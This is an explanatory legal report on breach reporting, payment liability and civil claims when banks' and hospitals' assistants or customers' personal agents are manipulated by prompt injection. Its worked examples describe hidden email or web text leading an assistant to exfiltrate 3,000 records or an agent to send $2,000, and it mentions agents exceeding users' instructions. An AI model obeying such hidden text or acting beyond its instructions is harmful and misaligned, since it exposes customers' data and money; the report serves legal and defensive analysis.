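HIPAA presumes that an impermissible disclosure is a breach unless a risk assessment shows a low probability that the data were compromised. If hidden text in a referral letter makes a hospital's drafting assistant include another patient's results, and a nurse sends the draft, that disclosure is presumed to be a breach. If the text changes a dose instead, the patient could be badly hurt without any HIPAA breach, because nobody received data they shouldn't have. In the EU, the same change to a patient's record could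 be a breach under the GDPR, whose definition includes alteration, and the harm to the patient could also make it a significant incident under NIS2.

### Failed attempts and flaws that researchers find

Most prompt-injection emails will probably fail, and the bank doesn't have to report each failure. If an email tells the assistant to open other people's accounts and the lookup tool blocks the request, no personal data is disclosed. DORA requires the bank to record significant cyber threats but makes reporting them to the supervisor voluntary. A threat is significant only if, among other conditions, it is highly likely to materialise at the bank or another financial firm. A single crude email wouldn't qualify, but a working attack spreading among banks that use the same model might.

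An attempt to manipulate a model can partly succeed. For example, an email might make a bank's assistant retrieve 50 other customers' account records before a filter blocks the reply. No outsider receives the records, so the risk to customers is low and the bank probably doesn't need to notify the data protection authority. It should still document what happened and why it decided not to report, because the next email may get past the filter.

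A flaw that researchers find, with no known victim, isn't by itself a breach. EchoLeak had no known victims, according to Microsoft. The board's guidelines give the example of a web hosting company that discovers an error in the code that controls what each user can see. If there is no evidence that anyone exploited the error, a notifiable breach may not have occurred, but the flaw may still show inadequate security. The same would be true of a bank that learns its lookup tool has been open to injection for six months. The bank would need to search its records for earlier attacks before concluding that there were none.

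Researchers can also cause a breach. A tester who proves the flaw by extracting real customers' records is an unauthorised recipient, even if they meant well. If the tester deletes the records promptly, the risk may be low enough that the bank doesn't have to notify, but testing on invented accounts avoids the problem.

### A timeline for 3,000 records

Suppose the bank never limited its lookup tool to the sender's account. Over 50 minutes, a hidden instruction in an email makes the assistant open 3,000 accounts and send the records to an outside address. The times below are invented, but the deadlines follow the current rules.

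| Time | Event | Effect on the deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March, 02:10 to 03:00 | The assistant sends out the records | None, because nobody at the bank knows |
| Tuesday 2 March, 09:00 | Staff notice the lookups and switch off the tool | The bank has to investigate at once |
| Tuesday, 15:00 | Logs confirm that the records left the bank | The GDPR's 72 hours and DORA's 24 hours start |
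| Tuesday, 19:00 | The bank classifies the incident as major | DORA's 4 hours start |
| Tuesday, 22:00 | The bank sends its initial notification to the financial supervisor, an hour before the deadline | DORA's 72 hours start |
| Friday 5 March, 14:00 | The bank notifies the data protection authority, an hour before the deadline | The GDPR's 72 hours end |
| Friday, 20:00 | The bank sends its intermediate report, two hours before the deadline | DORA's one month starts |
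| Monday 5 April | Final report due | DORA's last deadline, unless the bank has updated the intermediate report |

The GDPR's 72-hour period starts when the bank becomes aware of the breach, while DORA's 72-hour period, set by the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025), starts when the bank submits its initial notification. A bank that sends the initial notification early also brings forward the deadline for its next DORA report.

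Under the board's guidelines, a bank is aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. This allows a short investigation, but the bank can't postpone awareness by investigating slowly. DORA doesn't define awareness, so a cautious bank would count its 24 hours from 09:00 on Tuesday. The starting point makes no difference here, because the four hours from classification run out first. If the bank took three days to recognise the incident as major, it would still have four hours from that decision, but a supervisor would probably ask why it took so long.

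### Why this leak is probably major

The account database almost certainly supports a critical function, so the incident affects critical services. The leak very likely crosses the data-loss threshold, which requires harm to the bank's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements. The incident also lasted about 31 hours if the bank counts until it switched off the tool, longer than the 24-hour duration threshold. Crossing both thresholds makes it a major incident whether or not the attacker gained "access".

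Even if the bank treats the incident as having ended at 03:00, when the last record left its systems, the costs could still exceed the €100,000 threshold. With 3,000 affected customers, that would take about €33 each, including overtime, legal advice, communication and compensation. Press coverage also meets a threshold, so an incident that looked minor could become major two days later because a customer contacted a journalist. The incident probably wouldn't meet the client threshold, since 3,000 customers exceed 10% only if fewer than 30,000 use the service.

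Switching off the assistant can count towards classifying the incident as major, because one threshold is more than two hours' downtime of a service that supports a critical function, but this does not justify leaving a leaking tool running. The European Union's reporting template allows a bank that is unsure to report the incident and later reclassify it as non-major.

Banks must also check every month for incidents that share an apparent root cause and have occurred at least twice within six months. These count as one major incident if they collectively meet the criteria. For example, fraudulent refunds at the assistant's €4,000 daily limit would together exceed the cost threshold on the 26th day, although each day's refunds would be far below it.

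### Who else must the bank tell?

The bank doesn't file a separate NIS2 report, because DORA's reporting rules replace those of NIS2 for financial firms. An energy company in the same position would send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report a month after that. The bank's report may still reach the NIS2 authorities, because the financial supervisor passes on the details. Under DORA, member states can also require financial firms to send their reports directly to national cyber response teams.

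DORA doesn't replace the GDPR, so the bank reports to two authorities. The data protection authority will want to know about the 3,000 people and what could happen to them. The financial supervisor will also ask about the bank's systems and other firms. The bank must also tell the customers without undue delay if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. Names, addresses and payment histories would help a criminal impersonate the bank, so the bank would probably have to write to all 3,000.

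Banks get no extra time at weekends for DORA's initial and intermediate reports. If the final report falls due on a weekend or bank holiday, the bank can send it by noon on the next working day.

### The Digital Omnibus hasn't changed these periods

The European Union adopted the AI part of its Digital Omnibus in mid-2026, but the part on data protection and incident reporting is still a proposal. The member states' governments agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that this position would extend the GDPR deadline for reporting a breach from 72 to 96 hours and require notification only when the breach is likely to cause a high risk. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reports that negotiations were still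 waiting for the European Parliament's position in late November. EU leaders want to finish all the simplification packages by the end of 2027.

Under the proposal, the bank would still have to notify the data protection authority, because a leak of 3,000 account records probably creates a high risk, and it would have until 15:00 on Saturday to do so. The higher threshold would matter more for small errors, such as one balance sent to the wrong customer, which the bank might no longer have to report.

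There is no single reporting point for all these laws. The European Commission proposed one for the whole EU, but the governments prefer one in each member state, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The law firm blog Alston Privacy notes that the Commission's version would change how organisations submit reports but not what they must report, and that the only deadline it would change is the GDPR's. The reporting point could take 18 months to two years to start working after the law enters into force. Until then, the bank should prepare both reports from the same facts so that the two authorities don't receive different numbers.

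### Reports from product makers and AI providers

If the bank bought the assistant from a vendor, the vendor may have its own duty to report. Since 11 September 2026 the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe incidents affecting a product's security. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or other mitigation is available for a vulnerability, or a month after the fuller notification for a severe incident. The duty also covers products sold before the Act's other requirements start in December 2027.

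A vulnerability is actively exploited when reliable evidence shows that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. A researcher's private demonstration of a flaw doesn't meet that definition. Models' general tendency to follow hidden text is a harder case, because a vendor that reported it after every injected email would be reporting daily. It makes more sense to report a specific route through the product, such as a lookup tool that accepts any account number. The bank that built its own assistant probably isn't a manufacturer and so wouldn't have this reporting duty.

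The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents is narrower still because it applies only to high-risk systems, as the European Commission (2025) confirms in draft guidance. It therefore doesn't cover the customer-service assistant. Serious incidents include death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property, and infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights. An organisation generally has 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, and less time for deaths and the most serious disruption.

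Financial firms and medical device makers already report incidents under other laws. Under the AI Act, the draft guidance would require them to report only infringements of fundamental rights, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). If an attacker manipulated a bank's credit-scoring agent into rejecting applicants of one ethnic group, the bank might have to report under both the AI Act and DORA. A deployer that only uses a high-risk system must tell the provider about an incident immediately, which the draft interprets as within 24 hours. The provider must inform the authorities before it changes the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. The reporting duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the high-risk rules it depends on now start in December 2027 for credit scoring, so the duty will probably have little effect on banks before then.

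### Spain's first notification involving an AI agent

On 14 September 2026 Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, publicised the first breach notification it had received that attributed a breach to an AI agent. Markovic (2026) reports in *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* that the agent used a well-known language model to scan files and log in to an organisation's system. It then searched the application for weaknesses, found one, changed personal data and opened invoices. The agency didn't name the organisation or the model.

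The attacker used the agent as a tool to link the stages of the attack, according to the agency's description reported by Infosecurity Magazine. Because the agent was not the victim's own assistant, the case is legally simple. Someone entered a system without permission and altered its data. The case does not help determine whether a hidden instruction to a bank's own assistant counts as unauthorised access under DORA.

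The affected organisation supplied the facts, which were still under review. The agency also warned that the use of a particular model didn't mean that the model or its supplier had been compromised (The Straits Times, *Spanish data watchdog publicises first AI agent-linked data breach report*). One case can't show a trend, particularly since the AEPD (2026) counted 518 breach notifications in June alone. Other victims may not have known that an agent attacked them, so the true number of agent-linked breaches could be higher.

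### What the logs must establish

DORA's initial notification can be brief, but the final report must give the root causes. For the 3,000 records, "the model followed hidden text" would be true but of little use, because the bank can't fully fix that. The more useful root cause is that the lookup tool opened accounts unrelated to the email. To show this, the bank needs a record of three things:

- What the model read: the original email, including text that a person wouldn't see, along with the retrieved records and the bank's instructions at the time.
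- What it called: every request to a tool, with the account number, the result, the time and any refusal.
- What it sent: the complete reply, the recipient's address, and any links or images that could have carried data out.

Many organisations don't keep this much. The consultancy Kroll's *The Regulatory Cliff Edge* (2026) says that most agent deployments lack visibility into prompts, tool inputs and outputs, and intermediate steps. Kroll sells security testing and gives no figures for this claim. Kroll also recommends recording an agent's reasons for its decisions, but stated reasons are weaker evidence than the tool calls, because text that manipulated the model may also have shaped its explanation.

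Missing logs can make an incident look larger. If the bank can't tell which accounts the assistant opened, it can't show that the attacker obtained 3,000 records rather than 300,000. DORA requires an estimate when the real number is unknown, and a high estimate could cross the client threshold by itself. Poor logs may also make the bank aware of a breach later. The GDPR calls for measures that quickly reveal whether a breach has happened, so the authority could treat the delay as a separate failure.

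Complete logs are also a second store of sensitive data, and if a thief copied them, the bank would have another breach to report. The Spanish agency's guidance on agents supports both fuller logging and limits on it. apd.cat's *1 call from an AI agent = 1 new data output* (2026) reports the agency's warning that knowing a system's input and output isn't enough, while Letslaw's *AEPD Guidance on the Use of Agentic AI* lists the agency's advice to limit logs, pseudonymise records and set retention periods.

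One way to reconcile these aims is to store references instead of copies. In *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations*, Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026) propose this for agents that help financial firms' security teams. Where feasible, their system points to sensitive evidence in its original location. Its log is append-only, so nobody can quietly rewrite earlier entries. The log records prompts, retrievals, tool calls and approvals, as well as each refused request and the rule it broke. They don't claim to have validated the design in production.

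The bank might record which email and which version of the account record the assistant opened, without copying the customer's address or payments into the entry. It also needs to keep dated versions of both that the assistant can't alter. Otherwise, if the customer's record changes or someone deletes the email, the bank can't look up what the assistant opened.

The bank could keep the tool calls for longer than the full text. Six months is a sensible minimum for the calls, because DORA's check for recurring incidents covers that period. The bank could encrypt the full text more strongly, let far fewer people read it, and have a way to stop its deletion as soon as staff suspect an attack. An attack discovered after the text has been deleted would be harder to explain, but the tool calls would still show whose records the assistant opened.

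Investigators should also be careful about using another language model to search the logs. The logs still contain the attacker's instructions, and the second model may follow them too.

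## What if the agent belongs to the customer?

A bank can limit, log and switch off its own assistant, but it has much less control over an agent a customer brings. Personal agents such as Muse, which Meta launched in September 2026, can browse websites, make purchases and work inside the accounts their users connect. If an attacker manipulates one into sending money, the bank has to decide whether the customer authorised the payment. US and EU payment laws deal with stolen passwords and borrowed cards, but they don't clearly deal with software that had permission to log in and then followed an attacker's instructions.

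### How a personal agent gets into an account

The simplest route is for the customer to give the agent their login details, so it can use the bank's website as the customer would. The agent can also connect through a service such as Plaid, which collects account data for apps. Mother Jones reports that Muse uses such a service to help people analyse their spending. Some customers give Plaid their password, while others approve the connection on the bank's own site. Unlike a shared password, an approved connection can be limited to read-only access, so the agent can see the balance but can't send money.

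*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Meta's claim that Muse can't see users' passwords because they go into secure storage. This should make it harder for an attacker to steal a password through the agent. But the agent can still use the password, so an attacker who manipulates the agent doesn't need to see it. This is the confused deputy problem again, with the customer's software as the deputy.

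An agent that logs in this way has all the customer's permissions and leaves no separate audit trail, as National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) explains. Banks do recognise some agents. The brokerage Charles Schwab blocks 10 to 20 attempts by agents to move clients' money each week, but that figure excludes any agents it mistook for clients.

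Recognising the agent solves only part of the problem. Muse is the same software and uses the same password whether it is paying a bill for its user or following instructions hidden in a web page. The bank sees the payment order but not the conversation or web page that led to it.

### What large US banks have restricted

Most of the large US banks that announced a policy in October 2026 chose to keep outside agents from logging in as customers, but Wells Fargo chose to allow it and make customers bear the risk.

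| Institution | Agents that log in as the customer | What it allows or plans |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks them | Read-only data through services such as Plaid |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks them | Is developing connections that can't move money |
| Citigroup | Doesn't permit them | Limited read-only access through approved services |
| Morgan Stanley | Blocks them | No announced alternative |
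| Bank of America | Restricts them | Wants a person to authorise money leaving an account |
| Wells Fargo | Permits them at the customer's own risk | Can limit or end an agent's access at any time |

JPMorgan has also changed its terms so that, from 1 January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything the agent does. Wells Fargo's terms, in force since 24 November 2026, treat every payment an agent starts as authorised by the customer.

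There is little evidence of harm so far. The news site Axios reported that some agents had acted beyond their users' instructions, but Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed report of a customer losing money this way. Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. The banks' restrictions are therefore mostly precautions. They are reasonable given how often prompt injection succeeds in tests, but they aren't evidence of how common the problem is.

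### Customers' data and banks' deposits

The main objection is that customers should be able to decide who uses their data and acts for them. Banks and technology companies had a similar argument in 2019, when apps relied heavily on shared passwords. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan's Clampdown on Data Puts Silicon Valley Apps on Alert* describes Cushion, a start-up whose chatbot logged in to users' accounts and disputed bank fees, winning almost $1 million in refunds. One bank threatened to block Cushion and urged it to use an approved intermediary. The founder feared that this would stop the chatbot from disputing fees. A controlled connection can be safer than a shared password but still exclude services that cost the bank money.

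Personal agents could cost banks far more than refunded fees. An agent could move a household's spare cash from a current account paying about 0.1% interest to an alternative paying 3.3% or more. On $10,000, the customer would earn at least $330 a year instead of about $10. National Law Review cites an estimate that such transfers could cost US banks $47 billion a year. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports that JPMorgan is building its own tool for moving idle cash and that Schwab has launched an assistant called Charley.

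This motive doesn't make the security concern false. Read-only access protects well against unwanted payments, but it also prevents an outside agent from moving savings to a better account. If banks offered outside agents a payment connection with low limits, they could better answer the charge that they are protecting deposits. JPMorgan has given no timeline for such a connection.

US customers can't yet rely on the federal open-banking rule, known as Section 1033. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued the rule in October 2024, requiring banks to share account data free of charge with companies that customers authorised. Banking groups sued, a federal court in Kentucky blocked enforcement, and the first compliance date of 1 April 2026 passed without effect. In August 2026 the CFPB sent a proposed revision to the White House for review, but no final version had appeared by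 late October.

The bureau is moving to lift the ban on fees, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026). Berry's *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (2026) reports that experts expect either banks or technology companies to sue, depending on the fees. The revision must also settle who counts as a customer's representative, which could determine whether an agent's developer qualifies.

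EU customers have a firmer right. The second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) lets them use licensed companies to read their accounts or start payments, and banks must give those companies access. An EU bank therefore couldn't refuse a licensed provider just because the provider uses an agent, but it could probably refuse an unlicensed agent that logs in with a customer's password.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

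The leading US case on whether a user's consent lets an agent enter an account is about shopping. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 because the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser logged in to customers' Amazon accounts and shopped for them against Amazon's rules. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). In March 2026 a federal district court in California issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity because it found that the customers' permission wasn't enough without Amazon's.

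On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the injunction. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains the reasoning. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, applies to whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation. Comet sent screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity and received instructions back, but only the user's computer communicated with Amazon. The court therefore concluded that the user had accessed Amazon. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the opinion's description of the assistant as "a tool, not a person".

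The ruling covers only the federal law and a similar Californian one, so it doesn't give agents a right to access websites. A footnote also preserves Amazon's power to control access through its terms of service. The result could differ for an agent that has more autonomy or contacts the website from its developer's own servers.

The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law, and blocked Muse from its store. In the latest ruling, a federal judge dismissed part of the amended complaint but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, without yet deciding whether they are right (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 1 December 2026). The device could matter if the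 assistant reaches Amazon by a different technical route on iPhones and iPads, because the appeals court's reasoning depended on the route.

A US bank is therefore safer blocking an agent or enforcing its own terms than bringing an anti-hacking lawsuit. But those terms bind the customer, so a bank that sued over a breach might have to sue the person it was trying to protect.

### Who bears the $2,000 under Regulation E?

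Suppose a US customer gives an agent their bank password and asks it to pay a $90 phone bill. While looking for the bill, the agent reads a web page with hidden instructions. It follows them and sends $2,000 to a stranger through the bank's transfer service. The customer never sees the payment request.

Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, limits what a customer can lose to an "unauthorised" transfer. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer started it without actual authority and the customer got no benefit. But if the customer gave someone the means of access, such as a card or password, and that person exceeds their authority, the customer bears the whole loss unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers.

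The result depends on who started the $2,000 transfer, and there are three plausible answers:

- The customer did, using the agent as a tool. The transfer then counts as the customer's own, and the customer bears the loss. The Ninth Circuit's description of an agent would support this, but the court limited its ruling to anti-hacking law.
- The agent's developer did. The customer gave the developer the password, so the exception applies and the customer still bears the loss.
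- The attacker did, using the agent as a tool. The customer gave the attacker nothing, so the bank must refund the money. If the rule treats the password as stolen, the customer bears at most $50 if they report this within two business days of learning of it.

Comparisons with familiar situations give different answers about who bears the loss when an attacker hijacks a customer's agent. If a customer lends a card and PIN to a friend, and a fraudster tricks the friend into sending money, the customer probably bears the loss. If malicious software on the customer's laptop sends the money, the bank probably does. A hijacked agent resembles both, because the customer chose to give it access but an attacker controlled what it did. According to National Law Review, regulators have indicated that the law may need clarifying.

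Several other rules favour the customer. The bank must prove that the transfer was authorised, and neither carelessness nor a contract can increase the customer's liability. The new terms at JPMorgan and Wells Fargo therefore can't turn an unauthorised transfer into an authorised one, though a bank could cite them as evidence of how much authority the customer gave the agent.

The customer should immediately tell the bank to reject the agent's payments, because any transfers the agent makes after that would be unauthorised. The bank has to be able to act on that notice. National Law Review suggests that staff record the agent's name and that the bank be able to replace the customer's login details on request.

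Money lost through an agent's own mistake would be harder for the customer to recover than money lost to an attacker. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* describes a hypothetical agent that finds no credit left on a card and moves money from another account to finish a purchase. There is no attacker to treat as the person who started the transfer, and the customer may have received what they wanted to buy.

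### The same payment under EU law

Under PSD2, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. PSD2 also requires strong customer authentication, which means checking at least two of three things: something the customer knows, has or is. For an online payment, the approval must be tied to the exact amount and payee.

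The customer would usually have to use their phone to approve a €2,000 payment to a new payee. If the screen shows the amount and the payee's name and the customer presses "approve", the payment is very likely authorised. A customer who approves ten agent payments a week may well press "approve" without reading the screen.

The law is less clear if the agent can also approve payments, for example because it reads the bank's one-time codes in the customer's messages. The bank's records would show a correct password and code, but under PSD2 such records don't necessarily prove that the customer consented. The directive doesn't address software that presents a customer's credentials with the customer's permission. A court would probably have to use national law on agency and representation, which varies between countries.

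Even if the payment was unauthorised, the customer bears the whole loss if they were grossly negligent in failing to protect their credentials. PSD2 describes gross negligence as a significant degree of carelessness, such as keeping a PIN openly beside the card. Giving a password to a well-known company that stores it securely seems less careless than that, but giving an agent both the password and the codes after a clear warning from the bank is closer to it. The bank has to prove gross negligence. If it can't, a customer who did not act fraudulently bears at most €50, or nothing if the bank failed to require strong authentication.

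| How the payment happened | Regulation E | PSD2 |
|---|---|---|
| A thief steals the password and pays | The bank bears most or all of it if the customer reports quickly | The bank, except for up to €50, unless the customer was grossly negligent |
| The customer approves the payment to the stranger | Probably the customer | Probably the customer |
| The agent exceeds its instructions by mistake | Probably the customer | Unclear |
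| The agent follows hidden text and the customer sees nothing | Unclear | Unclear |

The EU's new Payment Services Regulation (PSR) will replace much of PSD2, but the European Parliament hasn't yet adopted it. Member states adopted their position on 29 October 2026, and Parliament's economic affairs committee has since backed the package. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) gives 14 December as the provisional date for the final vote. If the EU publishes the law in early 2027, the main fraud rules will probably apply between November 2028 and January 2029.

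The PSR gives consumers a new right to a refund when a fraudster impersonates their bank. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) describes this as protection for consumers whom the fraudster manipulates into paying. The right wouldn't help the customer in the example unless the web page pretended to come from the bank. Even then, the fraudster would have manipulated the agent rather than the consumer, so the bank could argue that the right doesn't apply.

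Some agent developers could themselves be liable. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the compromise text of the PSR, makes technical service providers liable, up to the amount of the transaction, if they fail to support strong customer authentication. It's uncertain whether an agent that merely enters the customer's codes would count as a technical service.

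### Agent identity and payment mandates

One proposal is for agents to identify themselves. Meta is developing a protocol, Poppy, that would signal to a company that a personal agent is acting for a customer. If the agent also signed each request with a cryptographic key, a bank could distinguish it from a thief who had only the password. In a dispute, the signature would be good evidence of which developer's software sent the order, but it wouldn't show what the customer had asked for or what the agent had read. There is also little reason for agents to identify themselves while banks and shops block the ones they recognise.

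A payment mandate would show more, because it is a signed record of what the customer allows, such as one payment of up to $100 to a named phone company this month. A bank that checked this mandate before paying would refuse the $2,000 transfer because both the amount and the payee are wrong. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, uses signed mandates.

If a transfer outside the mandate went through anyway, the mandate would be strong evidence in the EU that the customer hadn't consented. In the US it could work against the customer, because it might prove only that the agent exceeded its authority, and Regulation E puts the loss on the customer in that case. The customer could reply that lodging the mandate with the bank gave it notice that the agent's other transfers weren't authorised. That seems a fair reading, but the CFPB could remove the doubt by writing it into Regulation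 E.

A vague mandate proves much less. If the customer lets the agent spend up to $2,500 on a laptop from any seller, a fake shop can take $2,000 without exceeding the limit. The signed record would then help the bank by showing that the customer had agreed to that kind of payment.

To show that an attacker caused the payment, someone needs a copy of the web page and a record of how the agent responded to it. Neither the customer nor the bank is likely to have these. The agent's developer may have them, but it has little reason to volunteer evidence that its product failed. A bank that offers agents an approved connection could require developers to keep both and share them when a customer disputes a payment.

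Spending limits would help whoever bears the loss. William Fry's *PSR PSD3 EU payment services legislation is agreed* lists them among the protections payment providers will have to offer under the PSR. If the customer in the example had capped the agent's payments at $100 a day, the bank would have blocked the $2,000 transfer but still allowed the phone bill payment.

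## Who is liable to the person harmed?

A person harmed through a bank's assistant will usually sue the bank, and an injured patient will usually sue the hospital. They can't sue the assistant, because software isn't a legal person, and they can rarely find the attacker. What they have to prove depends mainly on the kind of loss. Courts compensate injuries and damaged property much more readily than lost money, and the EU has separate rules for leaked data.

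| Harm | Main claim | What the claimant must prove | Likely defendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant misstates a refund rule and a customer relies on it | Negligent misstatement or breach of contract | For misstatement: a careless false statement, reasonable reliance and a loss | The bank |
| Injected text makes it disclose a customer's records | GDPR Article 82 in the EU, usually negligence in the US | EU: an infringement that caused damage. US: carelessness that caused concrete harm | The bank |
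| It acts beyond its instructions, with no attacker | Breach of contract | The bank did something the customer hadn't agreed to, which caused a foreseeable loss | The bank |
| A hospital assistant's altered answer injures a patient | Medical negligence, and in the EU also product liability | Carelessness by the hospital, or a defect in the software, that caused the injury | The hospital, the software's maker, or both |

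### A wrong answer about refunds

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot said that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after the trip. Moffatt paid full price, applied within the 90 days, and was still arguing with the airline three months later.

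In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Moffatt won a claim for negligent misrepresentation over a statement by the airline's chatbot. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that the statement was wrong or misleading, that the airline had been careless, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. The airline was liable even though the chatbot had linked to the correct policy, because customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another.

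Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The airline may not have meant to go that far. The tribunal held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

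The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The damages should have been C$670.88 by its own figures for the two flights, but it made two C$10 arithmetic errors.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the airline defended the case poorly. Air Canada relied on contract terms that it never produced, so the tribunal didn't decide whether a clear term would have protected it. In a post titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* on a private law mailing list, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. The chatbot probably wasn't an LLM, since the conversation took place almost three weeks before ChatGPT was released, but the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology and would apply just as well to a language model.

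Lavy, Munden and colleagues give fuller guidance on English law in *Liability for AI Harms under the Private Law of England and Wales*, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published in July 2026. The Ministry of Justice backs the taskforce, but this statement isn't binding either. According to *AI liability*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, the drafters think a court would probably treat a chatbot's words as the company's own if the company presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority. This is less likely if the company clearly says that AI wrote the answers and nobody checked them.

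Few later rulings test either view. Whittaker, a lawyer and one of the experts the drafters consulted, writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that very few AI liability cases had reached the courts by the time of the statement. The nearest contrast to *Moffatt* is *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case that a Georgia court decided in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host was accused of embezzlement. OpenAI won, partly because the journalist had seen its warnings about errors and didn't believe the answer. The two decisions are compatible because a general chatbot with prominent warnings is different from a bank's assistant answering a question about the bank's own rules.

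Suppose the bank's assistant tells Ms Rossi that she has 90 days to dispute a €400 hotel charge, when the limit is 30. She waits 60 days and can no longer dispute it. To recover the €400, she would need a copy of the message and evidence that she would otherwise have complained in time. She would also have to show that the charge was wrong, because otherwise the assistant's mistake cost her nothing. A disclaimer would probably not help the bank much, because a bank that tells customers to take refund questions to the assistant can hardly argue that they shouldn't have believed the answers.

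### Leaked records under the GDPR

Article 82 of the GDPR gives anyone who suffers "material or non-material damage" from an infringement a right to compensation from the controller or processor. The customer has to prove the infringement, the damage and the causal link between them. But if the alleged infringement is poor security, the bank has to prove that its measures were appropriate, as the EU Court of Justice held in the Bulgarian tax case.

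In the earlier example, a hidden instruction made the assistant send 3,000 customers' records to an attacker through a lookup tool that could open any account. The bank would probably be liable to each customer who could show damage. If an attack succeeded despite appropriate security, the bank might owe nothing, even though the victims did nothing wrong.

The model supplier is harder to sue. As a processor, it is liable only if it broke a GDPR duty that applies specifically to processors, or acted outside or against the bank's lawful instructions. A supplier whose model follows injected text hasn't clearly done either, but it would have breached its own security duty if it left customers' prompts in public storage. If the bank and the supplier are both responsible, a customer can claim the whole amount from either.

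The Court of Justice accepts that minor damage can count, but claimants still have to prove it. In *Österreichische Post* (C-300/21, 2023) it held that claimants must show damage as well as an infringement, but that the damage doesn't have to reach any level of seriousness. In *MediaMarktSaturn* (C-687/21, 2024) a shop handed a customer's papers to a stranger and got them back within half an hour. The Court held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse isn't damage if the stranger never learned what the papers said. In *Quirin Privatbank* (C-655/23, 2025) a bank's employee sent a message about a job applicant's pay to the wrong person. The Court held that fear or annoyance can count as damage if the applicant proves those feelings and that the infringement caused them.

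Awards are usually small. In November 2024, in a case about data that outsiders had collected in bulk from Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that loss of control over personal data can alone be damage. It suggested that about €100 could be appropriate. At that rate, the 3,000 customers would receive €300,000. Few people would hire a lawyer for €100, so how much the bank pays depends mostly on whether a consumer organisation brings a claim for all of them.

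The UK has kept a version of Article 82. In *Farley v Paymaster* (2025), an administrator had posted police officers' pension statements to old addresses. The Court of Appeal held that claims need not reach a minimum level of seriousness, but that claimants' fears of misuse must be well founded. Customers whose records an attacker obtained would meet this test more easily than the officers, whose letters may never have been opened.

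### Leaked records in US courts

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 82, and HIPAA gives patients no right to sue. Victims of a leak mostly rely on negligence. They must prove that the defendant owed them a duty, that it breached that duty, that they were injured, and that the breach caused the injury. Each element must be shown to be more likely than not. Lawfare notes that the details vary by state.

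In federal court, claimants must have standing, which requires a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court let only 1,853 of them claim damages for the false match, because the bureau had sent their reports to other businesses. The other reports had stayed in the bureau's files, and the risk that it might send them out later was not a concrete enough injury to support a damages claim.

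Suppose injected text makes a US bank's assistant retrieve the records of 5,000 customers and try to send them outside the bank, and a filter blocks 2,000 of the records. The customers whose records were blocked would probably have no standing to sue, because nobody outside the bank saw their data. The other 3,000 are closer to the group that succeeded in *TransUnion*, but federal courts disagree about how much a victim must show beyond the theft itself.

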